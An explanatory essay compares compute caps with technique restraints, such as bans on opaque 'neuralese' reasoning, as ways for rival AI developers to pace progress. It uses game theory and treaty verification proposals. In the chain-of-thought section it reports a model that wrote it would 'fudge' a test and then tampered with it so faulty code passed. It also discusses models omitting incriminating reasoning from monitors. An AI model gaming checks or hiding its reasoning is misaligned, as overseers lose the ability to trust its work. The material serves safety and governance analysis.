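# Which AI restraints can rivals agree on? Limits on computing power compared with bans on specific techniques

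## What are chokepoint controls and technique restraints?

AI developers and governments that want to slow or steer AI together can use chokepoint controls, which limit an input that every developer needs and few firms supply, above all advanced chips. Or they can adopt technique restraints, which are agreements not to use particular methods, such as designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people who oversee it.

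The choice became a practical question within the industry on 28 July 2026, when employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need "the option to buy time". But they say each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They therefore ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Pacing here means deliberately moderating when developers build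 AI above a given level of capability, which need not involve stopping.

The signers include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures by 19 September, but support was uneven across companies. An unofficial tally in akrolsmir's plain-text copy of the first day's list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), attributes 533 of 1,134 signatures to Anthropic, 330 to OpenAI, 191 to Google and 62 to Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

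The AI workers' statement asks only for the means to slow AI down and doesn't specify which tools to build. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported, however, that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some doubt that pacing would work. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called it extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Amodei has since moved toward a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, "We must slow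 the pace".

### Compute, algorithms and data

Developers build AI systems from three technical inputs, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the AI triad. Data is the raw material, such as text from the web. Algorithms are the instructions for processing it, from the model's architecture to the details of its training. Compute, short for computing power, carries out those instructions. Combining the three takes skilled people.

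Governments can withhold chips more easily than datasets or algorithms, because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm without taking it away from its owner. Large training efforts need thousands of chips, in data centres that use a great deal of power and are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, inspectors can count them, and a handful of firms dominate their design and fabrication and the lithography machines involved. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on these properties. They admit in a footnote that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI which uses a lot of compute, biases them towards finding compute important, but they defend this focus because deep learning now predominates.

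A model learns during a training run, when software passes huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A bigger model, more data or another pass over the same data increases the count. The count excludes inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Inference also needs chips, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it accounted for the majority of all AI compute. A limit on training therefore covers only some uses of chips, and whoever enforces it has to distinguish training from inference.

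The numbers are so large that they are hard to grasp on their own, so the table compares some models with legal or proposed thresholds. Two of the thresholds come from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the size of the largest training run.

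| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: runs above this need approval and monitoring | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: no runs above this | Scher and colleagues |
| about 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | Scher and colleagues |
| about 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights | Scher and colleagues |
| just under 10²⁵ | Llama-3 70B | Epoch AI |
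| 10²⁶ | U.S. executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked: developers must report runs above this | Sastry and colleagues |
| about 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, the largest known run as of July 2026 | Epoch AI |

Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much training compute as gpt-oss-120B and five hundred times what the draft treaty would permit. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute rises tenfold in about 17 months, so the position of any fixed limit relative to the frontier changes quickly.

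### What each kind of measure limits

A chokepoint control is a limit on an input that every developer needs and few suppliers provide, chiefly advanced AI chips. On 7 October 2022, the United States imposed one by prohibiting the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restricting exports of the equipment for making them. The United States imposed that control on a rival, whereas the cap in the draft treaty would be a joint restraint. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so that inspectors could check compliance. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

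A technique restraint is an agreement not to research, or not to use, a particular method of building or training AI. The examples developers have argued about most concern how a model reasons.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much calculation the model can do in one pass. On a hard problem, a reasoning model therefore writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and uses them as input for the next steps, much as a person does long division on paper. Because the model learned from human writing, the steps tend to mean what they appear to mean, so an overseer can follow them. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes an experiment in which a model wrote that it would "fudge" a software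 test, then tampered with the test so that faulty code would pass. An architecture with opaque recurrence instead feeds the model's internal vectors (long lists of numbers) straight back in for further processing, so a calculation can continue without being put into words. Researchers call this "neuralese". It is tempting to use because it might give comparable performance at lower cost.

Even ordinary chains of thought are an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, stresses that a model can leave incriminating reasoning out of the text. It argues that the text is still worth reading because in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text at some point.

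*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts that argument into formulas. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable step and the next. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations D numbers wide and T tokens of text, it grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). If recurrent blocks replace the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, it grows in proportion to (L + T) × log D, so it rises linearly with the number of tokens rather than logarithmically. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 100,000 tokens, the two expressions are roughly 1,800 and 1.3 million, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors. Feeding vectors back in place of the written chain of thought also raises the depth drastically, assuming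 nobody can read the vectors.

The three authors, all at Google DeepMind, therefore suggest that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures", which is a first example of a technique restraint. A second comes from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The worry is that training a model on how its reasoning looks will make the text reflect its actual reasoning less faithfully.

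An outcome-based rule governs what the finished model must or must not be able to do and leaves the choice of method open. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, which shares an author with the *Policy Options* report, gives the example of a government announcing that it will buy only AI whose chain of thought exceeds some level of monitorability. Monitorability is how far an overseer can tell from the model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Korbak and colleagues propose a version for developers, who would weigh monitorability scores when deciding whether to deploy a model and might return to an earlier checkpoint if the scores fell during training.

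The practical difference is partly one of timing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of the depth measure that an assessor can apply before training starts, using only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. This version ignores ordinary post-training, some of which can make a chain of thought illegible in practice. A test of the finished model might catch that, but a participant in the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* objects that tests cover only the few behaviours that testers already know to look for. The discussion ends up considering a commitment based on both kinds of assessment.

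People also disagree about how to classify a ban on neuralese. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists three definitions in use: any recurrence that bypasses natural language, more than some number of serial steps before words appear, or the loss of monitorability. A ban using the first definition would restrain a technique, while one using the third would be an outcome-based rule. The second definition is hard to separate from ordinary engineering choices about model depth, because a 128-layer model looped eight times is no harder to monitor, in itself, than a model with 1,024 layers. The question became a practical one in September 2026, when a press report that OpenAI's Astra model loops its layers set off the dispute described in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

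A compute cap and a ban on recurrence also protect against different things. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP could be within the draft treaty's cap and still reason entirely in vectors. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would exceed the cap, but it could write out every reasoning step and so comply with even the strictest ban on recurrence.

### Companies, countries and states

Delaney and colleagues sort agreements on readable reasoning into voluntary commitments among companies, policy within one country, and agreements between states. Voluntary commitments might be enough if the burden on each company is small. If it is larger, a government can require every sufficiently advanced model in its jurisdiction to have monitorable reasoning, or reward such reasoning through procurement. An international agreement becomes necessary once governments fear that such rules would drive AI research abroad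 or leave their own industry behind.

The same levels apply to compute, and each leaves some developers uncovered. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. These are rough judgements, but they explain why the draft treaty is meant to cover every country.

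People who want coordination disagree about whether to begin with the labs or the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the U.S. government gets involved. Nolan reports that some experts think the companies need the government from the start, to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

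### Why "incremental" matters

An incremental technique makes models somewhat better or cheaper, and a developer who gives it up can usually find another with much the same effect. Chips have no such substitute, since developers need them whichever technique they use. This suggests the hypothesis that a joint limit on compute will restrain rivals more, and hold better, than a ban on any single technique.

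Sheffield and colleagues give this claim some support by listing several ways for a model to reason without words, all of which run on chips. COCONUT feeds a continuous vector back into the model where a token would go. Abstract chain of thought adds new tokens to the vocabulary that have no meaning from the model's original training text. A full-bandwidth transformer passes vectors along a channel parallel to the written text, and token superposition feeds in blends of several tokens at once. An agreement that named only COCONUT would leave the other methods available, so covering them all would require a general definition of opaque reasoning, which Sheffield and colleagues are trying to write.

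However, a developer loses little by giving up a modest advantage, which could make a technique restraint easier to agree on, depending on each party's incentives.

Some techniques bring large improvements. The transformer was one, and Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to what had been available before. Opaque recurrence could be another. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes an informal poll of technical AI safety people, who were asked how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI matches humans across the board. The median answer was about ten times, and the paper's author suspects that anything above roughly three would defeat attempts at coordination. The poll settles nothing, because the answers varied enormously and concerned systems that did not exist, but its median suggests more than a minor optimisation.

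The other half of the hypothesis, that controlling chips is enough to bind everyone, is also questionable, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10²⁴ limit to become more capable over time, "potentially much more", so their draft treaty restricts research into AI algorithms as well as compute.

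## When does a joint restraint hold?

A party that joins a restraint on chips or methods gives something up, expecting its rivals to do the same. The restraint lasts as long as each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, and expects the others to conclude the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. They differ in whether a party that is sure its rival will comply still has a reason to cheat.

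### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back or race. In each cell of the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. They can get 3 each only if somebody changes the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races.

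The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing now gives a developer 3 whatever the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither developer gains by changing course alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back gives A 4p on average, so it is the rational choice only if p is more than 75%. Two developers who are each 70% sure that the other will hold back will therefore race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint and neither wants to cheat.

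### Which game does AI development resemble?

Commentators often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the world order that follows is somewhere between the one you would choose and the one your rival would. You have a strong reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may outweigh the benefit of building superintelligence first.

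If extinction is worth 0 and survival in a world led by your own country is worth 1, rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5. Mutual patience is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise world, so patience is better if you value that world at more than about 0.56. Someone who thinks the compromise world is only half as good as one led by their own country would still rush.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates how risky AI must be for the race to become a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. It assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds superintelligence. Let W be how good it would be to win the race, D how bad a catastrophe would be, and q the chance that the winner's AI causes one. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D).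 Above that threshold, neither side wants to build while the other holds back, so the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how much a country would hate to lose the race, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

The incentives could favor restraint even more. An essay in Time compares AI to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where each person may do best to walk slowly. Carlsmith allows for a case like this, in which going slow can be the better choice whatever your rival does because your rushing adds to the danger from theirs.

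All of these results depend on what the players believe. Carlsmith notes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever its rivals do, and won't even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. One such government is enough to start a race, because a rival that would have held back now expects to do so alone, and so races too. According to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The crossover is at 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Amodei's and Musk's stated beliefs are compatible with a stag hunt, but only if they also think catastrophe is bad enough relative to winning.

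Matthew Barnett doubts that this kind of coordination problem exists. In a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, he starts from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society picks the pace of AI research at which the gain from faster growth balances the added risk of extinction. Barnett argues that each company already makes much the same calculation. A factory's pollution can fall on other people, but extinction would kill an AI company's founders, staff and investors along with everyone else. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also spread widely. On this view, companies that seem to be racing disagree with their critics about how large the risks and benefits are.

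Sharing the harm doesn't close the gap between private and common interest, because each side weighs only the difference its own choice makes. In Carlsmith's example, everyone would die in a catastrophe, so nobody can push the harm onto others. Yet a country that expects its rival to rush sees a 50% risk if it rushes too and a 60% risk if it holds back, so it concludes that rushing makes the world safer. Both countries can reason this way and end up with a 50% risk, when they could have had 10% if both had held back.

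In a follow-up comment, the commenter, apparently Barnett again, concedes that a slight lead can separate enormous profits from bankruptcy, but doubts that this makes progress much faster than would be best for society. The commenter argues that companies that truly wanted collective restraint would lobby for slower progress everywhere, and knew of none that did. The AI workers' statement and Amodei's call for a slowdown have since weakened that evidence. Barnett is more convincing when he says that people disagree about the facts. If a party refuses to slow down because it sees no danger, better evidence of danger will do more to persuade it than a better treaty.

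### How late can the others discover a breach?

Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties deal with each other repeatedly, because a party that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. How well this works depends on the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties.

Let c be what each party gets per month while everyone holds back, d what a cheat gets per month until the others find out, and n what each party gets per month once the agreement collapses. Parties care less about later months, so a discount factor δ multiplies each month's payoff once for every month of delay. With δ = 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for 28% of the same payoff today. The factor can also represent the chance that the race is still open next month. Let L be the detection lag in months, and assume that everyone abandons restraint for good once cheating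 is discovered.

Keeping the agreement is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in d for L months and n from then on, which adds up to [d(1 − δ^L) + nδ^L]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

c ≥ d − δ^L(d − n),

and rearranging this gives the condition

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − n).

With δ = 0.9, c = 3 and n = 1, if the payoff from cheating is 4, the right-hand side is one third and the agreement holds with a lag of up to about 10 months. If the payoff is 8, the right-hand side is five sevenths and the longest workable lag falls to about 3 months. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such payoffs for AI. The example still shows that an inspection system fast enough for one restraint can be far too slow for another.

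Impatience also shortens the lag an agreement can withstand. With δ = 0.8, which might describe a period when the race could be over within months, the longest lags in the same two cases are about 5 months and 1.5 months. An agreement that rivals could keep in a calm year might therefore fail when progress speeds up, even if inspectors work just as fast as before.

The condition also implies that modest techniques are not always easier to give up. If a restraint covers something minor, all the differences between payoffs might be a tenth as large: mutual restraint pays 1.2, cheating 1.3 and no restraint 1. The right-hand side is still one third and the tolerable lag still about 10 months. A small temptation to cheat makes a restraint more stable only if it is small compared with what the parties gain from mutual restraint. A ban on a slightly more efficient architecture could easily meet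 the condition if everyone greatly values the readable reasoning that the ban preserves. If the ban achieves almost nothing, it is no more stable than a larger agreement, and the parties may not bother to police it.

The condition fails if cheating wins the race outright. It assumes that a cheat drops back to n after discovery, but a country that has secretly built a decisively superior AI may have no rivals left to fear. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who made this objection in 2024. He thought any agreement near superintelligence would be unstable because "'breakout' is too easy". The other parties would have to discover the secret project and stop it before it succeeded. If the project took six months and discovery took seven, the parties' patience would not help.

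However, winning outright tempts only a party that expects to control the result. If a party does worse by cheating than under mutual restraint, even when nobody notices the cheating, then d is below c and the agreement can hold with any lag. This is the stag hunt again. The parties would still want inspections, because neither can see what the other believes about the danger.

### What makes rivals more likely to cooperate?

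In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, examined companies that would all prefer to develop AI carefully but fear that the careful ones will fall behind. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which concern payoffs. For each of these four, the table changes one payoff in the stag hunt by one point, and the last column shows how confident a developer must then be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

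| Factor | Meaning | Change to the stag hunt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | None | 75% |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 60% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone does less harm | 0 becomes 1 | 67% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a restrained rival gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 60% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | 3 becomes 2 | 67% |

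Greater trust helps developers reach the level of confidence in each other that a restraint requires, but it doesn't change that level. A one-point change in a payoff matters more if it applies when the rival complies, because a developer near the threshold already thinks the rival is more likely to comply than not. This favours measures that increase the rewards of a working agreement, or remove the gains from betraying it, over measures that only reduce the losses if it fails.

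These factors also help explain why AI is a hard case. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be more difficult between close competitors, since a little cheating could put either one ahead. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once, so companies would have much less reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. Trust and distrust can both be self-reinforcing, so they want companies to be open about their intentions and actions. They also see some value in forgiveness, because a misreading could otherwise start a spiral of distrust.

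Commenters on Sharpe's essay disagree about how exposed a country would be if it held back alone. Carl Shulman argues that if the United States paused without a solid agreement, China would close the gap, leaving both countries less room for caution at the most dangerous stage. Larks replies that China might slow down too, either because it felt less pressure or because it had relied on copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman partly accepts the point about copying but still expects the gap to narrow. In the stag hunt, the payoff for holding back alone is the 0 in the lower-left and upper-right cells. If Larks is right, that number should be higher, and rivals would need less confidence in each other to begin holding back.

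Katja Grace, who has disputed for years that AI development is an arms race, thinks people overrate the difficulty of joint restraint. In April 2026 she asked what was stopping the leaders of the industry from pausing. Sam Altman, Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all say that AI poses a huge danger, and they are rich, powerful and clever. If they decided together to pause, she finds it hard to believe that they couldn't win over the other people they needed or work out how to police the pause. They would also need China's leader, but she sees no reason to assume that he couldn't be persuaded.

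Commenters gave Grace several reasons for doubt. Some of these executives depend on investors who back them for their progress in AI, and they might lose power if they stopped. An executive may also believe that a rival's AI would almost certainly turn out badly, and so prefer a dangerous race to letting the rival win. Grace has a good case against the claim that coordination is impossible, since few of the people concerned had seriously tried it. But if four executives agreed to pause, each would have only the word of the other three. Their boards, successors and governments would also need to stay confident that the pause was holding, and a meeting can't ensure that.

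### How much can the parties let each other see?

States have faced the same problem with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries keep paying for arms when a deal to limit them would leave both sides better off. They argue that the inspections needed to expose cheating can also reveal military weaknesses. In their view, fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why deals fail, because a country can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. A deal must therefore allow enough inspection to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

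Their model makes the value of detection precise. In its simplest form, one country might arm in secret, admits no inspectors, and has a rival that relies on spies and satellites. A deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the attempt. S is the total value the deal creates compared with its collapse, G is what successful arming gains the cheat compared with punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If λ is 5%, the bracketed term is 0.05 when the rival has no chance of detecting the attempt, about 0.53 when it has an even chance, and 1 when detection is certain. Good monitoring can therefore multiply the expected loss from the same penalty by up to twenty.

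Inspections raise τ, but they also change what each side could expect from a conflict. Much the same applies to AI. An inspector checking what a data centre is training might also learn how the developer trains its models, or where its security is weak. Even a company that complies fully could refuse inspections for this reason, and its rivals would have trouble telling it from one that cheats.

Some technologies make the dilemma worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify technologies with both military and civilian uses by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If that use is widespread, a close look reveals more than the deal requires.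 Across 24 weapons technologies, they find the worst prospects for a deal in what they call the "dead zone", where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons.

For AI, the distinction that matters is between permitted and forbidden work, which may not match the one between civilian and military work. Still, the framework gives little encouragement, because identical chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and businesses everywhere use them. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, but they write that most of the technologies they excluded would have been widespread and hard to distinguish, and that states have never agreed to limit them. They add that states had little to gain from such limits, so this record may be a weaker guide to AI chips, where the stakes could be much higher. A limit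 on quantity may also avoid part of the problem, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what each one is doing.

### Five tests for a proposed restraint

These models and findings suggest five questions to ask about any joint restraint, whether it covers an input, a technique or the properties of a finished model.

1. Can the parties define it? Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may have no bright line between keeping it and breaking it. A company could then breach it by accident, or a rival could retaliate against a breach that never happened.

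2. Can the others see a breach in time? The permissible lag depends on how much cheating pays and how fast the field is moving. If a breach could win the race, discovery has to come early enough for the others to stop it. The monitoring must also reveal little enough that the parties will accept it.

3. What does compliance cost? The relevant comparison is between what a party could gain by cheating and what it gains from everyone's restraint. A costly restraint can hold if it prevents something much worse, and a cheap one can fail if it prevents nothing.

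4. How easily can developers replace what they give up? A good substitute lowers the cost of compliance, which makes agreement easier. But if the substitute brings the same dangers, everyone can comply to the letter while the race continues.

5. How many must join? Suppose restraint pays only if every other party complies, and each of them does so with a probability of 95%, independently of the rest. With five others, the chance that all comply is 77%, just above the 75% that the stag hunt requires. With six it is 74%, and a rational developer races.

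## Can countries agree on a limit on computing power and check it?

Proposals for an international limit on AI mostly rely on controlling chips. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make this practical: detectability, excludability (a seller can keep chips from a particular buyer), quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

Computing power can be detected and controlled only to a degree. A room with 50 chips is much harder to find than a data centre with 100,000. A seller can withhold new chips but can't take back the ones buyers already have. Sastry and colleagues call computing power easy to verify, but that is more true of how much a country owns than of how the country has used it.

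### Who makes the chips?

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. A packaging plant joins the two. Factories need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to make the most advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, names the firms that dominate most of these stages. The entry for Nvidia and the 90% figure come from Scher and colleagues (2025).

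| Stage | Suppliers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Designs the vast majority of AI chips |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% of the market |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The only three producers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No alternative at similar scale or yield |
| EUV machines | ASML | The only maker |

Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre where its owner installs it. If they couldn't monitor a factory, the draft treaty would require the factory to stop making AI chips until they could. China is the main exception to this concentration, with a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

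The concentration of the chip supply chain makes inspection easier but complicates the politics. Nvidia and Micron are American, ASML is Dutch, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and TSMC is Taiwanese. China would be joining an agreement whose chokepoints are mostly controlled by the United States and its partners. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which countries build separate supply chains, among the risks of controlling compute. The draft treaty would partly offset China's disadvantage, since members could normally buy chips from one another while outsiders could not. Taiwan's disputed status is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

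Monitoring factories also does not cover the chips that already exist. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Chinese owners have another 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners has 3.36 million. But Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

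Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on how many chips could have been hidden, not evidence that any were. But the draft treaty would require countries to find groups of chips only slightly larger than 16 H100s, so a million is a large margin of error.

### What would the draft treaty allow?

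A developer planning a training run between the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and its cap of 10²⁴ would first hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would also check that the developer used only methods from an approved list, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

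The limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. This lower limit is aimed at models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall published weights, but they could prevent anyone from improving those models with a large amount of extra training.

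Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose to cap the compute that goes into a model, which can be specified precisely but is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

### How would countries declare and find their chips?

Within 120 days, each country would have to find all its clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s and bring them into declared facilities. It would register the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

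Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The registration limit of 16 H100s is based on how long a forbidden run would take. At a realistic but optimistic level of efficiency, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone below the limit could therefore train small models freely, but breaking the cap would be impractical. Few individuals own that many H100s, so the rule would also not affect hobbyists, in line with a safeguard that Sastry and colleagues recommend.

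Neither side would simply trust the other's register. Domestic authorities could compare it with sales records, and foreign inspectors could check samples of those records. Satellites, electricity data and whistleblowers might reveal sites that a country had left out of its register. Scher and colleagues expect these methods to find data centres with 100,000 H100 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

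Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that satellites can pick out a site with about 10,000 H100s, which draws roughly 10 megawatts, because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one open-source classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do much better. But these results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

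Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking AI chips rather than searching for the data centres that house them. There are tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, and developers may learn to spread one training run across several sites. Tracking works well for chips that have not yet been made, but governments would still have to do some searching to find existing chips.

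### How would inspectors know what the chips are doing?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, from forbidden training. The draft treaty lets them require the owner to switch the chips off if they can't get enough assurance any other way, but this would interrupt services that people and businesses use.

A less drastic method is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares what each chip has been doing, inspectors confirm as much of this as they can, and everyone checks whether the unconfirmed time would have been enough for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is 77 times the draft's cap. To show that it hadn't broken the cap, its operator would have to account for nearly 99% of that capacity. Under a cap of 10²⁷, the same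 data centre couldn't break the cap in 90 days even if nobody checked it.

Inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the declared work in another data centre and comparing the results. In principle, they could do this without learning anything except whether the declaration was true. But the developer's code would have to run on machines that both governments trust not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

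They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while a chip answering a customer's question needs to send out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore allow groups of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Each group could serve customers but would share updates too slowly to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment but not the code. The method would lose its value if developers learned to train models with much less communication.

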